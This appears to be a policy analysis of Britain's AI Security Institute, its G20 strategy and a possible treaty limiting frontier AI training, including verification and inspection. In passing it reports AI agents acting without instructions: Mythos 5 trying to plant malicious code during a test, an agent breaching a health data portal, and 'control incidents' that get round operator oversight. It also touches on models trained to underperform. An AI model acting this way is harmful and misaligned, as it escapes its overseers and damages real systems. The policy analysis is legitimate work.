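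Developers control access to their models, and Washington can restrict it. Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States provided for the two institutes to share access to models. The published accounts of the Australian, German and Canadian agreements contain no such promise. Even if a developer were willing, an export-control order like the one of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, could stop AISI from inviting Australian or German testers to join its examination of a model.

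There is no publicly known case of a developer or Washington stopping AISI from passing a particular result to an ally. The White House's September request covered new models, not results that AISI already had. But a restriction on sharing results could easily stay secret, so the lack of a public example is only mildly reassuring.

The record of joint tests suggests that closed models are hard to share. AISI's blog index lists three assessments of individual named models run jointly with another government's institute. They covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3, and the partner each time was the American centre. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so AISI could have tested it with any member of the Network without asking the US government.

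### Whether demand becomes leverage

Apart from the United States, the countries that want British help do not build frontier models, so they cannot replace the access that AISI would lose in a dispute. But they can decide what to buy. Australia, Canada, Germany and Japan could, for example, all refuse to buy a model for government use until they had seen a British test result. A developer that shut AISI out would then lose public contracts in four more countries, and it might ask the White House to let the test go ahead.

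None of the published agreements comes close to this. The nearest is the Canadian one, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reports calls for standards compatible enough for the two countries to recognise each other's security practices. Recognition could eventually lead Canadian buyers to accept British tests but, as with accredited firms, it could also lead British buyers to accept Canadian ones.

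The United States could also put pressure on Britain's partners. Like Britain, they depend on American models and chips, but most have less to offer in return than Britain, which is a Five Eyes ally with a well-regarded institute. An American threat to restrict their access might persuade them to drop a condition that mattered more to the British government than to them. Kendall seems to have been considering the American reaction in April, when she said that work with other middle powers should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States.

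The demand for British expertise is therefore real, and Washington could not remove all of it, because other institutes would still want AISI's software, training and work on open-weight models. This demand gives Britain partners and goodwill, but neither the developers nor the White House would yet suffer much if those partners were disappointed.

### The G20's American principles

China and India are both in the G20, which makes it a better place than the Network to seek a worldwide agreement. But Burnham will inherit a set of principles that all the members backed in early September 2026, under the American presidency. The principles favour innovation, the use of existing regulators and rules aimed at demonstrated harms. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) calls them the Carolina Principles.

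Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, called the agreement a "historic moment of unity". Others were less sure of that unity. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president, pointed to the weaknesses that rogue AI models had exposed and said it was not easy for so many countries to agree. TechRepublic argued that China had signed for tactical reasons, because both superpowers benefit from light rules while they compete.

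As a G20 member, Britain also backed the principles. Less than three weeks later, Burnham called at the UN for global principles and standards. The two positions can be reconciled, because British ministers also prefer to use existing regulators and a technical standard doesn't require a new regulator. But Burnham's main fear is that AI systems will improve themselves beyond human control, which has not happened yet. An American negotiator could reply that Britain has agreed to concentrate on harms that have already occurred.

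Burnham's best answer would be the incidents of 2026, in which agents attacked real systems without instructions. These happened during tests and development, so they are demonstrated harms that are also evidence about future ones. AISI's experience would help him make that argument, especially because one of the incidents was its own.

In the same speech, Burnham also announced that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure, but he gave no details (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). If that partnership becomes valuable, ministers will have more to lose by pressing the White House too hard on global rules.

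### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when they meet in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) gives the dates and lists the four guardrails he wants in the compact. He put these guardrails to MPs at the hearing where he quoted AISI's letter. They are still broad principles, so the last two columns of the table are inferences about how they might work.

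| Guardrail | What negotiators would have to settle | What AISI could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | How to test whether people would notice and stop a misbehaving model | Its tests of agents and of the software that monitors them |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | What counts as an incident, who receives the report and how soon | Its experience of investigating its own incident in July |
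| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Who counts as independent and what access they get | Its testers and three years of results |
| AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Which kinds of misuse developers must prevent | Its attacks on biological and cyber safeguards |

The third guardrail matters most to AISI's position. It could give the institute a recognised right to examine models, but METR, the American centre or an auditor hired by the developer would satisfy the published wording just as well. Britain would have to argue either for naming AISI or for setting conditions that few others could meet, such as access to classified knowledge.

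Some developers accept parts of the idea. Dario Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that AI laws should include risk assessments, testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK. But PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI. Britain could join such a coalition and contribute a great deal to it, but would not be in charge.

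### Standards first, a formal agreement later

Britain's first job at the G20 will be to win support for technical standards on the development of advanced AI, according to a Politico report of 4 December summarised by enikos.gr. People in government described a two-stage plan. Countries would first agree standards, many already under discussion or development, that AI companies could largely police themselves. A formal global agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it.

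Starting with voluntary standards makes diplomatic sense because they fit the Carolina Principles, and American companies have already signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But companies that police themselves do not need AISI to check on them, so this easier stage would give Britain little beyond some influence over the wording. A later formal agreement with outside inspection could give Britain much more, but both superpowers are likely to oppose it.

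The AI Security Institute (AISI) is due to publish details of the standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, the institute argued that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model, and that several existing practices have not kept up. It wanted to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and said that it was not seeking to impose requirements. By early December, Downing Street was calling the forthcoming document "new international standards for discussion". A British proposal becomes an international standard only when other countries accept it, so AISI's more cautious description was probably the better one.

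American agencies have already published guidance on part of the same subject. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026).

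The American document also defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that get around the operator's limits or oversight. Mythos 5 seems to have caused one when it tried to plant malicious code in a real project during AISI's July test. An agent that did the same because of hidden instructions on a hostile website would not have caused one, since the definition treats those as instructions.

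Such choices would decide what companies have to report under Burnham's second guardrail. If AISI's definition differed from the American one, a company might have to keep two sets of records, and an American company would probably care more about the set kept for the American government. If AISI copied the American definition, agreement would be easier, but Britain would have shaped less of the result. AISI says it works with the American centre on these questions, so the two governments may avoid competing openly.

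### The complaint that nobody knows what Britain wants

Politico found many people who thought the plan was muddled. One Labour MP called the British approach a mess and said that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs Parliament's cross-party group on AI, told a conference that the four principles needed a lot of work. A person familiar with the preparations said Burnham and his team were still working on them over the weekend before he presented them.

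His allies deny that he was simply looking for an announcement, and Kendall says the government was discussing AI as a G20 theme before he took office. Some vagueness is useful at the start of a negotiation, because a detailed British text might give Washington something to reject before the talks began. But foreign officials can only support a proposal if they know what it is, and Politico reported that few people knew what form the compact would take.

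The timetable is a bigger problem. The Miami summit will have no separate session on technology, and the war in Ukraine will probably dominate it now that Trump has invited Russia. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, expected at most something very general on AI in Miami, such as a speech by Burnham, and detailed talks in 2027. But Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards.

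Standards may not be ready much sooner. Andrew Strait, who led AISI's work on societal resilience until August, told Politico that fully developed standards would take years. AISI could publish guidance in the meantime and revise it as models change. The Network has ten members who mostly agreed, and it still took from its San Diego meeting in December 2025 until July 2026 to finish a guide to the simplest kind of test. The G20 has about twice as many members, including Russia and China.

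### Washington and Beijing talk directly

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, have opened two channels on AI that do not include Britain. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a separate line for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios.

It is too early to say how much the talks will achieve. Only two months earlier, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the United States and China as moving apart. Trump had also just called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", and Gold (2026) noted in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that this set him apart even from Xi. But if American and Chinese officials want to warn each other about a dangerous model, they can now do so without a British go-between.

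This weakens the case for Britain as an "honest broker" between them. AISI could still supply test results for the talks, but only if China came to trust a tester from a Five Eyes country.

Countries outside the talks have a stronger reason to want British leadership. An understanding between America and China could affect Canada, Brazil or Kenya without giving them a say. One senior figure familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the government needed something close to a "coalition of the willing", the name for the countries supporting Ukraine. Such a coalition could adopt British standards without waiting for the superpowers, and its members could make compliance a condition of public contracts. But the Ukrainian coalition has spent nearly two years on plans for post-war security that have yet to take effect. Britain would also have competition for the leadership, since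 Canada's AI minister brought like-minded ministers together in September, three days before Norway and Finland called for binding safety measures.

### After the presidency

For a year, the G20 presidency will let Britain put AI on the agenda, choose which drafts the members discuss and get reluctant governments to meet. The next country to hold it can then choose another subject. This has already happened with the AI summits, which Britain began at Bletchley in 2023. Later hosts set their own themes, and in February 2025 Britain refused to sign the declaration at Paris.

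Supporters have a more encouraging precedent. Robert Booth of The Guardian, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026), compares Burnham's ambition with Gordon Brown's efforts during the 2008 financial crisis. When Brown hosted the G20 in London in April 2009, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which still coordinates the work of financial regulators long after Britain gave up the chair. But the board is based in Basel, its recommendations are not legally binding, and Britain is one of many members.

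AISI would keep a role after Manchester only if the compact gave it continuing work. Leaders could, for example, ask the Network to compare test results from different countries each year, with Britain as coordinator. That would be modest enough for Washington to accept, although the members could still appoint another coordinator. A right for AISI to inspect models would be worth far more but much harder to obtain. G20 negotiators usually settle the outline of a summit agreement by about March, according to Black, so Britain has only a few months to decide which to ask for.

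## What an agreement limiting frontier training would leave for a testing state to do

The Manchester Compact, as Andy Burnham has outlined it, would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model. Some researchers want an international agreement that would restrict such training. If governments agreed to let only a few states train frontier models, and persuaded Britain to promise not to train any, Britain could reasonably ask for a technical role in return. AISI would be its best argument for getting one.

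No government has proposed such a bargain, and Donald Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. But a disaster could change minds quickly, and Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have draft agreements ready if it does. They point to an American-led plan to phase down HFCs, gases common in refrigeration. The plan was fully drafted years before countries adopted it in 2016. Britain would negotiate better in a crisis if it had already decided what to ask for.

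### What the published drafts would require

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the race to build superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

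Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a similar limit might end. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed the agreement, and recommends that the limit last five years while a new organisation works out when larger training runs would be safe.

Both proposals would apply the same limit to everyone. An agreement that let only some states train frontier models would look more like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which allowed five states to keep their nuclear weapons. International inspectors mainly check that countries without such weapons are not building them. A similar AI agreement would send inspectors to Britain's data centres, while the models AISI wants to test would be in the countries with the lightest inspection. Britain would have to insist that the states still training models accept the closest scrutiny.

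Britain might also give up more than it seems by making its promise. Scher and colleagues propose forbidding governments to assist or host prohibited research, even if the company and its computers are in other countries. If the agreement held non-frontier states to a similar rule, Google DeepMind's staff in London might have to stop working on Gemini. That would be a much bigger sacrifice than forgoing a British frontier model, since Britain doesn't have one, and it would strengthen Britain's claim to something in return. But Google could move the work to California, so Britain might lose the jobs without slowing Gemini much.

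### The technical work

| Task | What it involves | How well AISI's skills fit |
|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | Deciding how much computing power or ability makes a model too dangerous, and revising the figure | Well |
| Testing declared models | Finding out what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold | Very well |
| Checking computing use | Confirming that the chips in declared data centres are not training a forbidden model | Poorly, because it needs hardware specialists |
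| Finding undeclared training | Looking for hidden chips, data centres and research teams | Poorly, because it is mostly intelligence work |
| Investigating incidents | Working out what an AI system did, why, and who was responsible | Well for the system's behaviour, less well for responsibility |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They therefore use computing power as a stand-in, and somebody would have to keep checking how closely it tracks ability. They cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ calculations two years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. To hold the permitted ability constant, governments would have to cut the limit by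 two-thirds every year, taking it from 10²⁴ to 10²² in a little over four years.

The draft treaty would slow this improvement by restricting research into better training methods. AISI could help show whether the restrictions were working by testing models trained in different years with the same amount of computing. If the newer models did much better, somebody was probably still improving the methods.

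AISI could also help governments decide when to relax the limit. Finke suggests, as one possible condition, that a capable model should withstand attacks by well-paid testers. In an earlier such trial, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system, and no tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. AISI's skill at breaking safeguards would be very useful because a dangerous model could pass a test run by a weak team. The signatories would still decide whether to relax the limit, but they would find it hard to decide without test results from AISI or another tester.

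Testing declared models is closest to what AISI does now. Under the draft, the treaty's technical body could ask for copies of a model during training and halt the run if those copies showed worrying abilities. AISI mostly tests finished models, so it would have to learn to judge partly trained ones, which often cannot yet follow instructions well. It would also have to work fast, because a developer pays for idle chips while its training run is stopped.

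Someone would also have to investigate incidents. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026, but officials did not disclose the breach until late September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. AISI knows how to read an agent's records and reconstruct what it was trying to do, partly from investigating its own failure in July.

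An agreement would make investigating AI incidents more important. Finke considers allowing larger training runs only if there have been few recent incidents, but warns that somebody who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose. One database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors. AISI could often establish what the AI system had done, but finding out who was behind it would usually take an intelligence agency or the police.

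### Models that nobody hands over

Testers can evaluate a model only once they have access to it. A government that trained one in secret would not submit it, so AISI could test every declared model perfectly without learning that another existed.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and billions more on hiding it. They think good verification should make cheating vastly harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take more than 25 years.

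Inspectors would have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 advanced AI chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect a cluster of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Governments would search using satellite images, electricity use, sales records and informers. Britain has people with these skills, but they work mainly at GCHQ and other agencies, not at AISI.

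AISI's staff could still help in small ways. The draft treaty provides for interviews with researchers who used to work on frontier models, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 researchers. An interviewer from AISI, particularly one who had worked at such a company, would be more likely than an ordinary official to notice an evasive answer about training. AISI could also test products on public sale to see whether any was more capable than its developer's declared training would explain. A product like that would be a reason to investigate, but not proof of cheating, because the developer might have found a better method.

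### The proposal to build verification technology

Checks on computing are the part of the job that Britain could most plausibly learn. tomsmilton proposes that AISI set up a team to develop technology for them. He runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that works on such technology, and openly says he is promoting his own business.

Inspectors in a data centre cannot tell by looking whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. But training usually requires the chips to exchange much more data with one another, so inspectors could fit cables that are too slow for training but fast enough for answering questions. They could also measure the building's power use and network traffic, or have the operator declare every job and then rerun a sample on chips that the inspectors trust. If the results differ, the operator may have lied about what the chips were doing.

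None of this is ready to support a treaty between rivals. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to secure controls built into chips against a capable state that feared being caught. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) drew on 18 expert interviews and found that researchers had proposed many checks but given less thought to combining them. A badly chosen combination could create new weaknesses instead of covering the old ones.

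The field is small enough for Britain to make a difference cheaply. tomsmilton estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work on it full time and that total spending so far is below £15m. He thinks a £10m project would put Britain in the lead. That sum is about 15 per cent of AISI's annual budget, or a twelfth of the new money in the October Budget. However, another country could take the lead from Britain for a similar sum.

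AISI's researchers know how to question and attack a model, but they would need to learn how the chips and networks of a large data centre work, how to recognise signs of tampering, and how to follow a training run from the inside, which developers do not currently let them do. They would also have to write inspection procedures that protect trade secrets and that rival governments accept. The National Cyber Security Centre could help with the hardware, and AISI would also draw on the chip designers around Cambridge.

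As a first step, he suggests that AISI use its existing skills to try to fool other people's verification systems, for example by disguising a training run as ordinary use. Later it could invite other governments and companies to joint experiments, perhaps in British data centres or on the Isambard supercomputer. Britain did something similar in 1988 and 1990, when it ran mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove it was obeying the rules without revealing secrets.

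Cavanaugh and Camilleri also list verification among the subjects AISI might work on with ARIA, the government agency that funds ambitious research. They warn against spreading AISI's technical staff too thinly and do not want the institute to become a research funder, whereas tomsmilton wants it to award grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's caution seems right, because AISI already struggles to build tests faster than models outgrow them, and ARIA exists to fund research. AISI could concentrate on attacking the verification systems that ARIA paid others to build.

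Verification technology would also probably give Britain less leverage than tomsmilton hopes. He compares it to the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML, which no other company can match. But China would not install a British monitoring device unless its own engineers could examine it for hidden functions, and after that they could probably copy it. Britain would gain more leverage from having people who understood the devices when governments negotiated.

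But China might find the technology easier to accept than AISI's usual work. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential parameters and training processes. A device that reported only whether a data centre had exceeded the limit would reveal much less than giving British testers access to a model.

### Sweden, Norway and the nuclear test ban

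Sweden and Norway had no nuclear weapons, but they gained a part in nuclear negotiations through their expertise in seismology. Britain might hope to gain a part in AI negotiations in much the same way. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the earth much as an earthquake does, so a ban on testing would work only if other countries could tell the two apart. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because, as Scher and colleagues note, they were difficult to detect.

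Sweden's defence research institute ran a seismic observatory at Hagfors. NORSAR, a Norwegian research centre near Oslo, had a large array of instruments whose combined recordings could pick out faint signals. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament committee in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international system for exchanging seismic data. Scientists from the nuclear powers took part, but Ola Dahlman, a Swede, chaired the group from 1982 until 1996, and Frode Ringdal, a Norwegian, was its scientific secretary.

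The group tested its ideas in three large trials. In 1984 more than 30 countries spent two months exchanging basic measurements, such as when a signal had arrived and how strong it was. In 1991 they exchanged fuller recordings, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed them. The last trial began in 1995 and ran continuously, with one main data centre near Washington, so diplomats negotiating a complete ban could see a working prototype of the system that would monitor it.

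The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted much of this design. It provides for 321 monitoring stations, 170 of them seismic, and 16 laboratories. The other stations detect sound in the sea and air or collect radioactive particles. A data centre in Vienna sends the results to member states. The group's work shaped how the stations would share their data and made it harder for opponents of a ban to argue that nobody could monitor one.

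The nuclear powers kept the larger decisions for themselves. The group's mandate did not allow it to judge whether its system was good enough for a treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1988 they measured explosions at each other's test sites. The nuclear powers largely settled among themselves what would count as a test. Under the 1996 treaty, they can still use their own satellites and instruments, and each government decides for itself whether a suspicious event was an explosion.

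The nuclear states also decided whether the ban would bind them. The treaty can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most of the monitoring system works anyway, and it detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. Sweden and Norway had helped to build a lasting system, but this gave them no power to make the nuclear states accept the treaty.

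The work also took 20 years, from the group's creation to the treaty's signing. Nuclear physics changed slowly enough for a seismic station to stay useful throughout. Tests of AI models go out of date much faster, as AISI found with Zero Energy.

### Laboratories for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers Britain a better model of a formal role. When its inspectors need a sample analysed off-site, they send it to at least two laboratories that the treaty's organisation in The Hague has approved. To stay approved, a laboratory must keep passing tests in which it identifies chemicals in samples prepared by the organisation. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down is one of the approved laboratories.

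A similar system could work for AI. The treaty's organisation could send each candidate laboratory a model with a hidden weakness, or one trained to underperform, and approve only the laboratories that found the problem. AISI would probably do well. If the rules allowed laboratories to be removed from the approved list only for failing the tests, the United States could not remove AISI because of a dispute with Britain.

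The role would be secure but not exclusive, because more than 20 laboratories have had this approval for chemical weapons. The arrangement needs several laboratories, since a government can always accuse one of bias. After the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok nerve agent, but Russia rejected the British account. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons collected its own samples and sent them to other approved laboratories, which confirmed the identification. If AISI accused a Chinese developer of breaking an AI agreement, Britain would also need other approved laboratories to confirm the finding.

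### Seismic waves and model access

Norway could record Soviet nuclear tests without Soviet permission, because seismic waves from the Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya reached Norwegian instruments within minutes and no foreign government could stop them. Norway did rely partly on the United States, which had paid for much of the NORSAR array.

AISI can examine a closed model only if the developer lets it, and the developer's government can forbid that. A state can gather some evidence about AI without permission, by using satellites to photograph data centres and measure their heat, or by downloading open-weight models. But a data centre's heat does not show whether the model inside it could help somebody make a biological weapon, and the open models are some months behind the best closed ones.

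Inspectors have to collect samples of chemical weapons inside the country concerned, so the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges governments to let them in and allow them to take samples to a laboratory. A comparable AI agreement would have to oblige the frontier states to hand over their models, instead of leaving AISI to ask each developer for access. Britain would be better off copying the convention's legal duties than hoping to repeat Norway's success with better instruments.

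### Terms Britain could seek

Britain's promise not to train frontier models would give it the most leverage before it signed the agreement. Afterwards the frontier states would have what they wanted, so Britain would need an agreement that left them worse off if they broke it.

| Term | Who could break it | What breaking it would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models on a fixed timetable | A developer, or a government that told it to wait | Almost nothing, unless a late test also delayed the release |
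| Places in an inspectorate | A government that refused British inspectors | Some suspicion, but little else if other inspectors were available |
| Hosting a laboratory | A frontier state that stopped sending models, or members that moved the work | The expense and delay of building and staffing another one |
| A right to resume training if access ends | The United States, by withholding chips | Probably little, unless Britain could train a model without them |

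Guaranteed access is the most useful of these because AISI could start using it at once. The timetable would have to cover models a company uses in-house, and specify how many days AISI gets and which version of the model it tests.

British staff who joined an inspectorate would gain experience they could not get at home, including a close view of how frontier models are trained. But Scher and colleagues would have only American and Chinese inspectors approve large training runs. They would let both the inspected country and the country requesting the inspection approve the team for surprise inspections of suspected sites, so China could reject anyone from a close American ally. British inspectors also could not share most of what they learned with their own government, because no other state would trust them if they did.

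A laboratory would be harder to remove than an inspector because it would have secure buildings, specialised computers and trained staff. The frontier states would be nervous about sending it complete copies of their best models, because a spy could steal them. They might prefer to give it access over a network, but they could then cut off that access within hours. A laboratory that held its own copies would give Britain a much more secure position, so Britain should negotiate for those copies before it negotiates over the laboratory's location.

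The right to resume training may be the weakest protection, though it looks like the strongest. Finke recommends that a state leaving the agreement give four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest recent frontier data centre took to build. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months. Finke's limit applies to training, not construction, so Britain could start building on the day it gave notice, but even if it matched the 12-month plan, it would have to wait about a year to start training.

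Britain would also need chips, most of which American companies design. Scher and colleagues would require the treaty's technical body to approve every transfer of AI chips between members, and would give the United States and China a veto over that body's decisions. The government that had cut off AISI's access could therefore also stop Britain from resuming training. Britain could keep a reserve of chips and people who knew how to train large models, but that would be expensive, and other members might suspect it of preparing to cheat.

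Britain could make its right to withdraw more credible by sharing it with Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. If all five could resume training when any one of them lost access, the United States would risk gaining five new competitors over a dispute with one. The other signatories would dislike this, because a dispute about testing could then end the limit on training. Finke would leave the right to withdraw out of the agreement if no country outside it had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

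### A refusal under the new terms

A guaranteed-access clause might require a developer to give AISI each frontier model at least 20 days before anyone outside the development team uses it. The clause could let a government hold the model back for up to ten days for security reasons, with written notice, but the 20 days would start only when AISI received the model.

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on day 30 and must give it to AISI by day 10, because testing takes 20 days. The White House tells the developer to wait for an American review, as it reportedly did in September 2026, and the delay again lasts 17 days. AISI receives the model on day 27 and finishes on day 47, so the launch is 17 days late. If the model would have earned £100m a week, as in the earlier example, the delay costs the developer about £240m. This gives the developer a good reason to ask the White House to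 hurry, which it did not have in September.

Because the clause is not limited to public releases, it would also have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to approved partners. If the American government thought a model too dangerous for British testers, it would also have to keep the model from American customers.

The White House might tell the developer to launch on day 30 anyway. Britain could then complain to the treaty's governing body. Under the procedure Scher and colleagues propose, the United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. But the governing body acts only by consensus, so the United States, as a member, could block any penalty. To prevent that, Britain would need a rule barring the accused state from voting.

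Other members could bar the model from their markets until AISI had finished testing it. If those markets accounted for 20 per cent of the developer's sales, the company would lose £20m a week, or about £49m by day 47. Waiting would have cost it £240m, so it would still do better by launching. Waiting would be cheaper only if the agreement shut an untested model out of those markets for more than 12 weeks.

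An American president could still leave the agreement. With the notice period Finke recommends, the clause would protect AISI's access for another four months. American withdrawal would release Britain from its own promise only if the agreement provided for that.
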